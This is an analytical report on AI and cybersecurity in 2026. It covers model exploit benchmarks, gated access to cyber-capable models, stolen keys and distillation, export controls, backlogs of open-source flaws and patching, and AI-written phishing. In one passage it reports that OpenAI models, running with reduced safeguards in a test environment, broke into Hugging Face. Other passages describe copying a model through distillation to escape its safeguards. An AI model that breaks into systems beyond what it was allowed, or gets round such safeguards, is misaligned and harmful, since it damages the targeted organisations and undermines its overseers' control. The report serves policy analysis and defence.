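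On a simulated company network with 32 steps, the same size as The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for the best earlier open-weight model. It never reached the top tier, which the most capable closed models reached on an average of about 20 of the 41 flaws.

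These scores allow a rough estimate of the lag in months, if the network was indeed The Last Ones and the testers gave the models similar computing budgets. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had averaged 16 steps there, so Kimi K3 was about five months behind on that measure. Mythos Preview had first finished the whole attack in April, about three months before Kimi K3 did, though one success in ten is weak evidence. Both figures fall within the three to seven months that Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt give for Chinese models in general. Kimi K3 had still not matched Mythos Preview's spring performance in writing the most dangerous exploits, so its lag there was more than three months, by an unknown amount.

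Woodward and Rogoyski call the gap "real but narrowing", though it is doubtful that it is narrowing for exploit-writing. Kimi K3 scored eight points higher than the previous best open-weight model on an exploit-writing benchmark, but GPT-6 Astra has since scored 100% on the same benchmark.

For the comparison, the testers switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure everything they could do. A criminal without vetted access gets GPT-5.6 Sol with its safeguards on, and it completes 1.5% of advanced requests. The safeguards on Kimi K3, the open-weight model, did not stop it from attempting attacks, so it may already be more useful to that criminal even though it is weaker. Kimi K3 is inconvenient to run because its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each, but a gang or an intelligence service could rent the machines.

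Critics of gating are right that open-weight models will catch up, but supporters can accept this, because they need only claim that each new generation of models gives defenders a few months' lead. Their position is weaker because attackers don't have to match the newest model. Once an open-weight model is good enough to break into an ordinary company, restricting a far better model doesn't protect that company unless someone has already used the better model to fix its software.

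### Stolen access and copied models

Attackers can also try to get around access restrictions, most easily by stealing a customer's API key, the string of characters that identifies an account to the developer's service. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case in which criminals stole one and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. Someone with a stolen key looks like a legitimate customer, so vetting doesn't stop them and monitoring may be slow to detect them.

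Stronger account security makes it harder to steal access to a model. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI accepts API requests only from internet addresses the customer has registered in advance, so a thief would need access to the customer's network as well as the key. A developer can also cancel a stolen key, but it has no way to disable stolen weights.

Another route is distillation, in which a copier sends a very large number of questions to the stronger model and trains a weaker model to reproduce its answers. The copy is usually imperfect, but the copier controls it entirely and decides what safeguards, if any, it has. Developers can look for the large volume of queries, and a copier who can only reach the filtered public version will collect few examples of attacks. Filtering is a partial defence at best, because much of hacking skill is general coding skill, which the filters let through.

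Every new customer makes a leak more likely. If each organisation had an independent 1% chance per year of letting its access leak (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 11% with 12 organisations and 87% with 200. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt raise the same concern, writing that security depends on the developer, its contractors and every partner. This concern conflicts with the complaint that too few people have access.

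### Who is left out?

Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing has only about 200 members, and the first 12 were large technology firms that already employed many security experts.

The usual reply is that outsiders benefit indirectly. When Microsoft or a maker of remote-access software fixes a flaw, the kitchen-equipment maker gets the patch without using the model. This argument is good when applied to widely used commercial products, but weaker for software a small firm wrote for itself or a server it set up badly, since no Glasswing partner will look at either.

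Open-source software, whose code anyone may use and change, is an awkward case because large companies depend on projects that a few volunteers maintain. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations through Glasswing, added a $35 million fund of usage credits in August, and in October launched free regular scans for projects that ask for them. Somebody still has to read the reports that the scans produce. OpenAI lists "democratizing cyber defense" first among the five parts of its published cybersecurity plan. Individuals can apply for Daybreak Blue, so a lone maintainer could get access if they can pay for a subscription plan and a hardware key.

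Access is less certain in other countries. *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing* (Hale, 2026) reports that the telecoms group BT was the first British firm to join Glasswing publicly. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* reports that a small number of Indian organisations have access but that their names are undisclosed. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) notes that Anthropic also declined to name the organisations it added in June. There may be good security reasons for withholding the names, since thieves could use a published list to work out where to look. But it also means that nobody outside can check whether the choices were sensible. The World Economic Forum pointed out in April that there are no globally agreed rules on who should have access to such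 systems.

### Why did Anthropic find so little misuse of its strongest models?

Anthropic's September report offers the most direct evidence on whether restricting access works. It covers malicious operations, from espionage to fraud, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The people behind them used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case, an instance of illicit distillation, involved Fable or Mythos-class models.

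The restrictions may have worked. Anthropic says that safeguards greatly reduce these models' ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. If many attackers had been getting through easily, the company would probably have caught at least one using Fable or Mythos for an attack. The fact that it found none is some evidence that the restrictions had an effect.

But the finding is just as likely if attackers did not need the strongest models. The same report describes hackers who ran campaigns against many victims with Opus and smaller related models, and Anthropic considers AI more dangerous for speeding up every stage of an attack than for writing exploits at scale. Attackers also gain little from a model that can break a browser if they can get in through unpatched systems or default passwords, and Woodward and Rogoyski observe that the AI-assisted campaigns seen so far relied on such familiar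 weaknesses.

Attackers who had spent months building tools around Opus also had little time to switch. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public around 10 June, less than three months before the end of a nine-month period, and export controls then took its two most advanced models off the market for 19 of the remaining days.

Anthropic can report only what it detected, and a skilled intruder using a vetted customer's account would be among the hardest users to detect. It describes the published cases as notable and novel examples, not as typical misuse. It also can't see what happens on OpenAI's services or on a rented machine running Kimi K3. If Fable refused an attacker who then downloaded an open-weight model, Anthropic would record the refusal as a success.

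Counts of refused requests would help to separate these explanations. If many known attackers tried Fable, failed and went back to Opus, the safeguards made a difference, but if hardly any tried, demand was low and the safeguards haven't been seriously tested. Anthropic writes that sophisticated actors continuously test its safeguards, which suggests some demand, but it is hard to tell how much without numbers for each model. For now, the finding is weak evidence that restricting access works and somewhat better evidence that weaker models are enough for much crime.

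The one exception, the distillation case, deserves more attention than its size suggests. Whoever was behind it had enough access to try to copy a Fable or Mythos-class model. A successful copy could be used in any number of later attacks, and Anthropic would see none of them.

### When the government controls the gate

Until the summer of 2026, American developers largely decided who could use their models. That June, a US executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

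On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to require Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreign nationals living in the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off worldwide. Companies and public bodies in allied countries got no warning, and their contracts gave them no remedy. The models returned on 1 July. Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations after the government approved it.

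Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. The government also asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI did. Legally, the government only used an existing export power and made a voluntary request. But a company that has just watched a competitor lose its two best products will think hard before refusing even a voluntary request, so the critics have a point about how the system works in practice.

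There is still a reasonable case for state involvement. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue that developers have limited insight into national security risks, while the government has classified intelligence and knows which systems its own work depends on. A government may be better placed than a company to decide that a port operator should get access before a bank. But a formal licensing system would normally have published criteria and a way to appeal, and this arrangement has neither in public view. In early November, officials were refusing to release information about how the framework operates, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

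Other countries learned in June that Washington can take a defensive tool away from them within days. Woodward and Rogoyski think that most states cannot solve this by building their own frontier models, because two countries control about 90% of the computing power involved. Their recommendations include negotiating guarantees of access and keeping open-weight models as a fallback. They admit that the danger is mostly in the future, because basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions.

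Export controls meant to keep dangerous capabilities out of foreign hands may encourage allies to rely on Chinese models that no American official can restrict. A ministry that lost access to Anthropic's models on 12 June could have downloaded Kimi K3 by the end of July, if Moonshot kept to its timetable. The strength of this effect depends on how long such interruptions last, and 19 days is probably too short for many organisations to change supplier.

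Controls on customers also don't cover how developers use their own models. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were running in OpenAI's own test environment with reduced safeguards, and no customer was involved. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude from this that regulators pay too much attention to the terms on which models are released to the public and too little to how organisations deploy and contain them.

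### Differential access

Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt call the strategy of shaping who can use cyber-capable models, so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers, "differential access." Glasswing and Daybreak are already forms of it. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt object that the companies concentrate on managing who gets access, while many of the most important defenders lack the money or staff to use a powerful model once they have it.

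A town's water company would gain little from an invitation to use Mythos if nobody there could connect the model to the company's systems, check its findings or pay the bill. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt estimate that Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, and they compare defending with only the most expensive models to shooting down cheap drones with multi-million-dollar missiles. They want agreements with developers to cover both the most capable models and cheaper ones that are good enough for routine work.

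Most of their proposals are for the US government. It would negotiate access for federal agencies, contractors and operators of critical infrastructure, and use AI to repair government-owned software, which Glasswing's commercial partners have no reason to examine. It would also try automated penetration testing on federal systems, using software to attack a network with the owner's permission and find its weak points. If that went well, the US cybersecurity agency CISA could offer the service to local governments and infrastructure operators that could not run it themselves.

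The companies have taken some steps in this direction. Anthropic's new programme for critical infrastructure sends engineers to work on site with the people who protect power grids and water systems. This is closer to what the water company needs than a login would be. But such help is expensive, and companies choose where to offer it. Public money would be easier to justify for places that no developer has a commercial reason to visit.

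Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt also warn that faster discovery of vulnerabilities can leave infrastructure operators worse off if they can't act on what the models find. A hospital, for example, can't restart its systems for every patch because it needs them running all day. They want national laboratories, developers and operators to build AI systems that recommend other protections when patching isn't feasible. Such a system might recommend disconnecting a vulnerable scanner from the hospital's network until an engineer can update it.

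## Can defenders repair flaws as fast as AI finds them?

Some defenders can. Large software companies have so far fixed the flaws they make public about as quickly as they did before they had Claude Mythos Preview. The volunteers who maintain much open-source software are falling behind, and many organisations that have to install patches were already behind in 2025, before any model of that class existed. AI has made flaws much easier to find, but most of the other work of repairing them still takes people's time.

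### The steps of a repair

Suppose an AI model finds a flaw in an open-source library that reads compressed files. The kitchen-equipment maker uses remote-access software that contains a copy of the library, which nobody at the firm has heard of. Several people who don't know each other have to act before the firm is safe from the flaw.

Finding flaws is now faster than repairing them. An AI model reads the code, identifies where it might fail and tests each possibility. The person running it may work for the software's maker, for an AI company or independently.

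Somebody then has to reproduce the fault and judge how much damage it could do. Anthropic has six outside security firms do this for flaws that its models find in open-source software. If the flaw is real, the finder reports it privately to the maintainer, the person or team responsible for the library. By convention, the finder then keeps the details secret for 90 days, or until around 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Governments may learn of the flaw earlier. Mosk notes that Chinese rules require companies to tell a ministry about flaws in their products within two days.

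The maintainer has to write a fix that removes the flaw without breaking the programs that rely on the library. Releasing the fix usually involves more than one organisation. The maintainer publishes a new version of the library, and the company behind the remote-access software then has to build that version into its product and issue an update. Around this time, the flaw usually gets a public record with a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which researchers use to track it.

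Finally, the kitchen-equipment maker's IT staff have to notice the update, test it and take the server down for an evening to install it. Phones and browsers mostly update themselves, but servers and factory equipment often don't.

### Why a patch also helps attackers

A published patch shows attackers where the flaw was, because they can compare the old and new versions of the program. If the new version checks the size of a file before opening it and the old one didn't, the old one probably mishandles files of the wrong size. With open-source software, the change itself is public, often with a note that explains it.

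Turning that clue into a working exploit used to take a skilled person. AI models can now do part of this work, as the ExploitBench scores show. Attackers paid attention to disclosures long before such models existed. Mosk cites earlier research finding that attacks on a flaw could increase by several orders of magnitude after disclosure.

If no attacker knew about a flaw before its patch was released, users who haven't installed the patch are worse off after the release. Withholding the patch would not solve the problem, because users would stay exposed and someone else with a similar model might find the same flaw.

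### How a backlog grows

A backlog of unfixed flaws grows by the number of valid reports that arrive minus the number that people can deal with:

backlog after *t* months = starting backlog + (monthly arrivals − monthly capacity) × *t*

Suppose a group of maintainers starts with no backlog, receives 500 valid reports a month and can fix 300. The backlog grows by 200 a month and reaches 1,200 after six months. If the maintainers work through reports in order, a new report then waits four months. Raising capacity to 500 a month would stop the backlog from growing but would not shrink it. At 600 a month, clearing the backlog would take a year.

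Sensible maintainers fix the most serious flaws first. If 100 of the 500 monthly reports are serious, they can fix all of those, and the backlog will consist of minor flaws. This makes a large backlog much less alarming, provided that somebody can tell quickly which reports are serious, which also takes skilled people's time.

The number of flaws reported may also fall eventually, because old code contains a limited number of them and developers can use the same models to catch new ones before release. A two-year surge would call for a different response from a permanent rise, but the figures so far cover only the increase, so it is too early to tell which this is.

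### Open-source maintainers are falling behind

Anthropic has used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May 2026, the model had found 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside firms, had checked 1,752 of them and judged 1,587 to be real, but rated only 1,094 as high or critical. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 flaws of that severity to maintainers, including some that nobody had independently checked, because some maintainers prefer raw findings. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530.

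Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches: much of the 90-day period remained, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the people doing this work were overloaded. Some had asked the company to report flaws more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can include only flaws already patched.

More recent figures, from November, cover flaws of every severity, so they must be compared with a different starting point. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to an open-source security mailing list, gives the equivalent totals for 22 May (Coopersmith, 2026). The November totals come from Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

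| Flaws of all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Flaws reported with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, Anthropic's total of reported flaws grew by about 650 a month and its total of patches by about 100, so the backlog roughly tripled. The November total of reported flaws would have been higher, but Anthropic found many duplicates and stopped counting them, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026).

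The 90-day period can no longer explain the gap, because by 2 November maintainers had known about every flaw in the May column for at least 164 days. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those 1,596 flaws, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of them. Duplicates and unannounced fixes could raise the true share a little, but many of the patches must have gone to newer reports, which lowers it.

A report that hasn't led to a patch isn't always a sign of danger. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without an independent check, so some will be false alarms. Others describe real faults in code that an attacker can't normally reach, and a maintainer may reasonably decide not to fix them.

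Maintainers also haven't seen most of the candidate flaws that Anthropic's models have found. By November the models had produced 37,966 candidates, and at least 28,000 of them had been neither reviewed by an outside firm nor reported directly to maintainers. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 as real, but only 1,862 of those had reached maintainers after that review. Some of the rest duplicate flaws that maintainers already knew about, but Anthropic says it is also withholding many confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity to report them.

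### Can outsiders trust the counts?

Nearly all of these numbers come from Anthropic, and they also serve as advertising for its product. In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that there was "something fishy about the data" and that Anthropic wanted people to take its word. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws. It partly addresses the complaint by publishing a hash of each finding, a kind of digital fingerprint that lets outsiders check later that the details match. A matching hash shows that the company didn't rewrite the finding afterwards, but not that the flaw was serious.

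Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the published ledger about five months into the project. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. At that time, the dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, but the ledger listed only 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainer rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

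The difference in ratings matters more than the bookkeeping. It fits the May review, in which reviewers upheld Claude's high or critical rating for 62% of the flaws they checked. If a maintainer with 40 reports can't rely on their severity ratings, someone has to read all 40 to find the urgent ones.

Garrity also doubts that more than 90% of the reviewed findings are real, because the ledger contained more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. This objection is weaker, because a withdrawn entry can still describe a real flaw. Anthropic withdraws an entry when it edits the details and creates a new one, for example. But 18 flaws in the ledger had been patched before Anthropic reported them, which shows that other people do find the same flaws while a report is waiting to be sent.

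Companies that repair their own code have moved much faster. Anthropic reports that customers used its Claude Security product to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to ownership, because a company can change its own code immediately, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and private reports. AI can evidently help write patches, but someone who knows the software still has to decide whether to accept them.

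### What access did for large companies

The best evidence on companies with money and staff comes from a study by Mosk, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London. It compares 13 firms that had early access to Mythos Preview (Glasswing's 12 launch partners and IBM) with firms that did not.

The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, from Huawei to small router makers. Anthropic's terms barred all of them from using its models throughout. A second group contains 26 large firms outside China, such as Oracle, Adobe and Intel. Some of these may have gained access when Glasswing expanded in June, so Mosk ends that comparison in May.

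The method, difference-in-differences, takes the change at firms with access and subtracts the change at firms without it over the same period. In simplified form, Mosk estimates

log(1 + *N*) = firm effect + month effect + *β* × access + error

where *N* is the number of flaws in a firm's products that became public in a given month. The firm effect removes lasting differences, such as Microsoft being larger than a router maker, and the month effect removes anything that affects every firm at once. What remains, *β*, is the estimated effect of access.

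From October 2025 to September 2026, *β* was 0.784, which means firms with access disclosed about 120% more flaws than they otherwise would have (e^0.784 is about 2.2). They had averaged 29 a month each, so this is about 36 extra a month. The number of high-impact flaws rose about two and a half times, and the number of flaws that firms credited to their own security teams rose from about 4 a month to 32. Firms were also publishing flaws sooner after reserving CVE numbers for them, so they weren't simply clearing out old reports.

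The estimate holds only if disclosures would have grown at the same rate in both groups without Mythos. Mosk found no sign that the groups were diverging before the launch, and a test using a false launch date one year earlier showed no effect. Compared with the large non-Chinese firms, however, the increase was only about 40% and weakly significant. The difference is partly because that comparison covers only the first two months after the launch, when the effect was still growing.

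Earlier models may also explain some of the doubling. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February, and Chinese firms couldn't use it either. When Mosk allows for a separate change from February, the estimated effect of Mythos falls to about 63%. It is therefore safer to credit the doubling to Anthropic's 2026 models together than to Mythos alone.

Faster discovery did not slow the repairs that Mosk could measure. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and passes them to vendors, records when it reported each one and when the vendor fixed it. Firms with access were no slower to fix flaws than others, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions, which package open-source programs for users, still took a median of one day to fix a flaw in these firms' software after its publication.

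Even before the launch, though, Glasswing firms had fixed only 28% of the flaws in the Zero Day Initiative sample within 90 days. Both measures also leave out flaws that nobody has yet fixed and disclosed, so they would miss a backlog. Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 high or critical flaws in about a month, while Mosk's estimate amounts to roughly 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms. At that rate, disclosing 10,000 flaws would take about 21 months. The comparison is rough because Glasswing had around 50 partners by then, and companies can often repair their own online services without a public record. Still, Mosk accepts that limited capacity to fix flaws may be delaying their disclosure.

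### Did attackers lose ground?

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. That share then fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the share for Chinese firms. Disclosing more flaws can lower the share even if attackers exploit just as many, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that defenders had started to outpace attackers.

From January 2024 to March 2026, the 13 firms disclosed about 340 flaws a month in total, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of those (1.9%) within three months. If disclosures doubled to 680 and attackers still exploited 6.5, the share would fall below 1%, but attackers would be no worse off. Mosk's results look similar. The number of exploited flaws did not change relative to the large non-Chinese firms, and Mosk attributes the lower share to dilution and calls the fall "suggestive rather than established".

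Recorded exploitation didn't rise with disclosures, which is somewhat reassuring because each extra disclosure could have given attackers a new target. A standard scoring system rated the new flaws as likely to attract attacks as the earlier ones, and the number with public exploit code rose by about two thirds, in line with disclosures. But recorded attacks are few enough that Mosk can rule out only a doubling, not a smaller rise, and attackers may return to a flaw long after the study's three-month window.

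A fall in the number of zero-days would be better evidence that defenders were getting to flaws before attackers did. Mosk found no such fall, but a real benefit could easily have gone undetected. The Glasswing firms have only about four zero-days a month, and attackers had probably prepared most of those used between April and September before Mythos launched.

The study also follows each flaw only until the vendor releases a fix, so Mosk did not observe whether users installed it. A flaw in the kitchen-equipment maker's server counts as fixed on the day the patch comes out, even if the firm installs it months later.

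Glasswing also affected companies that had no access to Mythos. After the launch, independent researchers who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese vendors. The added reports help those vendors find flaws they would have missed, but the vendors have to handle them without Mythos.

### How long do users have to install a patch?

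Mosk also identified when the first public evidence of exploitation appeared for flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026, and tracked those flaws until late October 2026.

| Whose software | Share of flaws exploited | Exploited flaws already under attack at publication | Median days from publication to first evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing firms | 2.4% | 57% | 0 |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms | 1.4% | 44% | 6 |
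| Chinese firms | 1.6% | 25% | 175 |
| All other firms | 1.5% | 41% | 17 |

As far as anyone knows, attackers did not exploit the great majority of flaws, so an organisation that can identify the dangerous few doesn't have to install every patch at once. But more than half of the exploited flaws in Glasswing firms' products were already under attack when they became public, which left defenders no time to patch before the attacks began. Installing the patch quickly would still have protected anyone the attackers hadn't yet reached.

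These flaws all became public before Mythos Preview launched, so the table is only a baseline and can't show whether AI has shortened the interval. Since the launch, attackers have begun exploiting only five flaws in Glasswing firms' products within the 90 days after disclosure, too few for Mosk to estimate a new interval. ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026) says Verizon's latest report found that attackers can now compromise systems in hours rather than months. That may be true of some attacks, but Verizon's data also predate Mythos.

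Organisations often take weeks to install fixes. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers vulnerabilities that the US government has catalogued because attackers are known to use them. The median time to full repair was 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier. Organisations fully repaired only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38%.

The median organisation also had 50% more flaws to deal with. If the two figures can be combined, an organisation that had repaired 38 of 100 flaws was now repairing 39 of 150, or 26%. It was repairing about as many as before, while the number left open rose from 62 to 111. The repair rate would then have fallen because the number of flaws outgrew a fixed capacity to repair them, much as in the example of the 500 reports, and not because organisations had become less diligent.

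Attackers seem to have benefited. Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR* reports that 31% of the breaches in Verizon's data began with an exploited vulnerability, up from 20% the year before, while the share that began with stolen credentials fell from 22% to 13%. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that credentials had ranked first throughout the 19-year history of Verizon's report.

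Mythos Preview can't have caused this change, because the data end in autumn 2025. Weaker AI tools may have contributed, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that Verizon raised the possibility. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that the researchers put more weight on slow patching. The repair figures support that view, although they don't explain why the number of actively exploited flaws grew so much.

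### More patches than ever

The number of flaws to patch has grown sharply since April 2026. Microsoft disclosed an average of about 100 flaws a month before then and 592 a month from June to September. Over the same periods, Google went from 70 to 671 a month, and Oracle, which was not a launch partner, went from 28 to 719. Across all software, Mosk's totals work out to about 3,800 new CVE records a month up to March 2026, 9,600 a month from April to September, and roughly 15,500 in the first four weeks of October.

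Epoch AI, which studied serious flaws at 21 large organisations, considers it almost certain that easier discovery accounts for some of the rise, though AI may not account for all of it. An IT department's work doesn't grow in proportion to the number of flaws, because one monthly Microsoft update can fix hundreds of them with a single restart. The extra work comes from products that need separate updates, and from deciding which updates can't wait for the usual maintenance evening.

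Britain has begun testing its own systems with AI, and Project Dromos found more than 1,300 flaws across 18 government departments, according to *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences* (Chapman, 2026). That is about 72 per department, but the danger depends on how many are serious and how soon the departments fix them.

The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes a pilot that used AI to search departments' public code for flaws. The team limited the search in advance and filtered out doubtful findings, which kept human reviewers focused. The officials concluded that "Finding isn't the same as fixing", because each finding still had to join the ordinary queue for repairs. The pilot suggests that an organisation can keep the checking manageable when it chooses how much to search, but open-source maintainers can't limit how many reports strangers send them.

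### Why some organisations patch slowly

The number of known flaws an organisation has open at any time is roughly the number of relevant patches per month multiplied by the average number of months it takes to install them. Suppose the kitchen-equipment maker needs 10 serious patches a month and takes 43 days to install each one. It will have about 14 known flaws open. A hospital that needs the same 10 but takes six months will have 60. If the number of patches triples and neither organisation gets faster, the firm will have about 42 open flaws and the hospital 180, so the same rise in discovery adds far more open flaws at the slower organisation.

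Hospitals often have good reasons for being slow to install patches. A failed update on a scanner or an infusion pump can harm a patient, which is far more serious than losing a morning's work on an office laptop. A medical device's manufacturer may also have to test a patch before the hospital can safely install it.

Slow patching is only part of the problem for hospitals. In Verizon's data, 20% of healthcare breaches began with an exploited vulnerability, compared with 38% in manufacturing, and staff mistakes were a persistent cause of healthcare breaches. Reporting rules differ between industries, so the gap may be narrower than it looks. But a hospital with little money might do as much good by preventing mistakes as by patching faster. The kitchen-equipment maker, as a manufacturer, has more reason than most to worry about its server.

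Small firms tend to lack staff. The person who installs patches may also order the laptops and answer the phones, or may be a contractor who visits once a month. These firms often have no list of the software they run, so nobody realizes that a warning about a compression library applies to a device in the office. They also depend on other companies, so a firm that installs every patch it receives can still lose its data through a payroll provider that didn't install its own. Breaches involving a third party, such as a supplier, made up 48% of Verizon's total.

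Old equipment may have no patch to install. A metal press can last for decades, far longer than the maker of its control computer will keep issuing updates, and replacing the computer may mean replacing the press. Home routers and security cameras are cheaper to replace, but their owners rarely think about them. In Mosk's data, most of the exploited flaws in Chinese products were in routers and cameras, which attackers infect in large numbers and combine into networks. For half of the exploited flaws in Chinese products, the first evidence of exploitation came more than 175 days after the flaw was published. Some of that delay reflects slow detection, but attackers also have little need to hurry when owners will never install the fix.

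Slow organisations can fix flaws faster if someone else does part of the work. The British government now scans the internet-facing systems of public bodies, including health and local authorities, for known weaknesses. The government says the service has greatly cut the time these bodies take to fix some of the most serious weaknesses, according to The Record's *After years of government cyber trouble, UK turns to automated scanning*. Central scanning means a small council doesn't have to find vulnerable programs itself, but it can't supply a patch for a machine whose manufacturer has stopped writing them.

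## How much has AI added to phishing and scams?

AI has made it far cheaper to write a deceptive message tailored to one person. In experiments, such messages draw more clicks than mass mailings, but they don't clearly outperform messages written by skilled people. Nobody knows how much more money victims have lost as a result. In the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), complaints that mention AI account for $893 million, about 4% of all reported losses, but the amount AI added could be much lower or much higher.

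### Why cheap tailoring matters

A target is worth attacking when

chance of success × gain > cost of the attempt

Suppose one attempt in 200 succeeds and each success brings in $500, so an attempt is worth $2.50 on average. If a tailored message takes $10 worth of somebody's time, the attacker loses $7.50 on each one and would do better to send the same crude email to everybody. If the message costs $0.10, the attacker makes $2.40.

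Cheaper tailoring makes more people worth attacking, even if the messages are no more convincing than before. By the same calculation, if a message costs $10 and has a 0.5% chance of success, the attacker must take at least $2,000 from each victim to break even, so he looks for finance directors and wealthy pensioners. If the message costs $0.10, he needs only $20 from each victim, which nearly everyone has.

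*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) estimates the economics of spear phishing, or phishing aimed at a particular person. Researching a target and writing the email by hand took about 34 minutes. The paper's AI tool did the same job for about four cents. In the middle version of the economic model, a tailored email earns about $1.70 before costs, whether a person or the AI writes it, because 54% of recipients click, 2.35% of clicks lead to money, and each success is worth $136. A person on the average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour who spends half an hour on the email loses about a dollar, while the automated email makes nearly $1.60. Building the tool costs an estimated $16,120, so the attacker has to email about 10,000 people to break even.

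The model's logic is more useful than its totals. The 2.35% comes from legitimate online marketing and the $136 from an industry estimate. The model also leaves out the work needed to get money from a victim after the click, such as talking them through a bank transfer, and Heiding and colleagues accept that this probably makes their profit estimates too high. Their widely repeated figure of up to 50 times more profit comes from this model, not from real criminals' financial records.

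### Where "4.5 times more clicks" comes from

Microsoft (2025) reported a click rate of 54% for AI-automated phishing emails, "a 4.5× increase" on the 12% for "standard attempts". PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often* called the standard attempts "human ones" in its headline. Microsoft's summary cites no study, but the source is almost certainly the experiment by Heiding and colleagues. Both percentages match that experiment, as does the claim about 50 times more profit that PC Gamer quotes from Microsoft's full report.

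Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities. They told the volunteers to expect targeted marketing emails, but not phishing, and randomly divided them into four groups of about 25. The control group received an ordinary spam email, which the researchers had toned down until email providers stopped blocking it, and 12% clicked. The second group received an invitation to join a research project, written by human experts, and 54% clicked. For the third group, an AI tool searched the web for information about each person and wrote each one a separate email, and 54% of this group also clicked. The fourth group's emails were produced by the same tool, but a person could correct its work, and 56% clicked.

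The 4.5 is therefore 54% divided by 12%, which compares tailored AI messages with a generic one. The AI messages did no better than those written by human experts. The experiment is good evidence that relevant messages work better than irrelevant ones, and that AI can now make a message relevant for a few cents.

Even the tie between AI and the experts is uncertain. In a group of 25, one more click moves the rate by four percentage points, and the experiment could easily have missed a true gap of 20 points. The experts also wrote one message for their whole group, while the AI tailored its messages to individuals. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), gives the same click rates, so its later date doesn't mean the evidence is new.

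### A much larger trial

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) provides the best field evidence. It tested phishing emails on 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university, as part of the university's security training. Given only an employee's email address, a program searched the web for it, AI models summarised what they found about the person, and another model wrote an email from an invented sender, such as a conference organiser. This method could produce personalised emails for the roughly half of employees who had some public information online.

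| Type of message | Clicked, Heiding and colleagues | Clicked, Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 12% | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | Not tested | 3.7% |
| Tailored, written by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Tailored, written by a person | 54% | 24.2% |

The click rates in the two columns aren't directly comparable, because Heiding's volunteers had signed up to receive emails about their field, while the German employees had been warned that a phishing exercise was coming. Czybik and colleagues also used small open-weight models on their own hardware, as a criminal might to avoid an AI company's monitoring, and stronger models would probably have done better.

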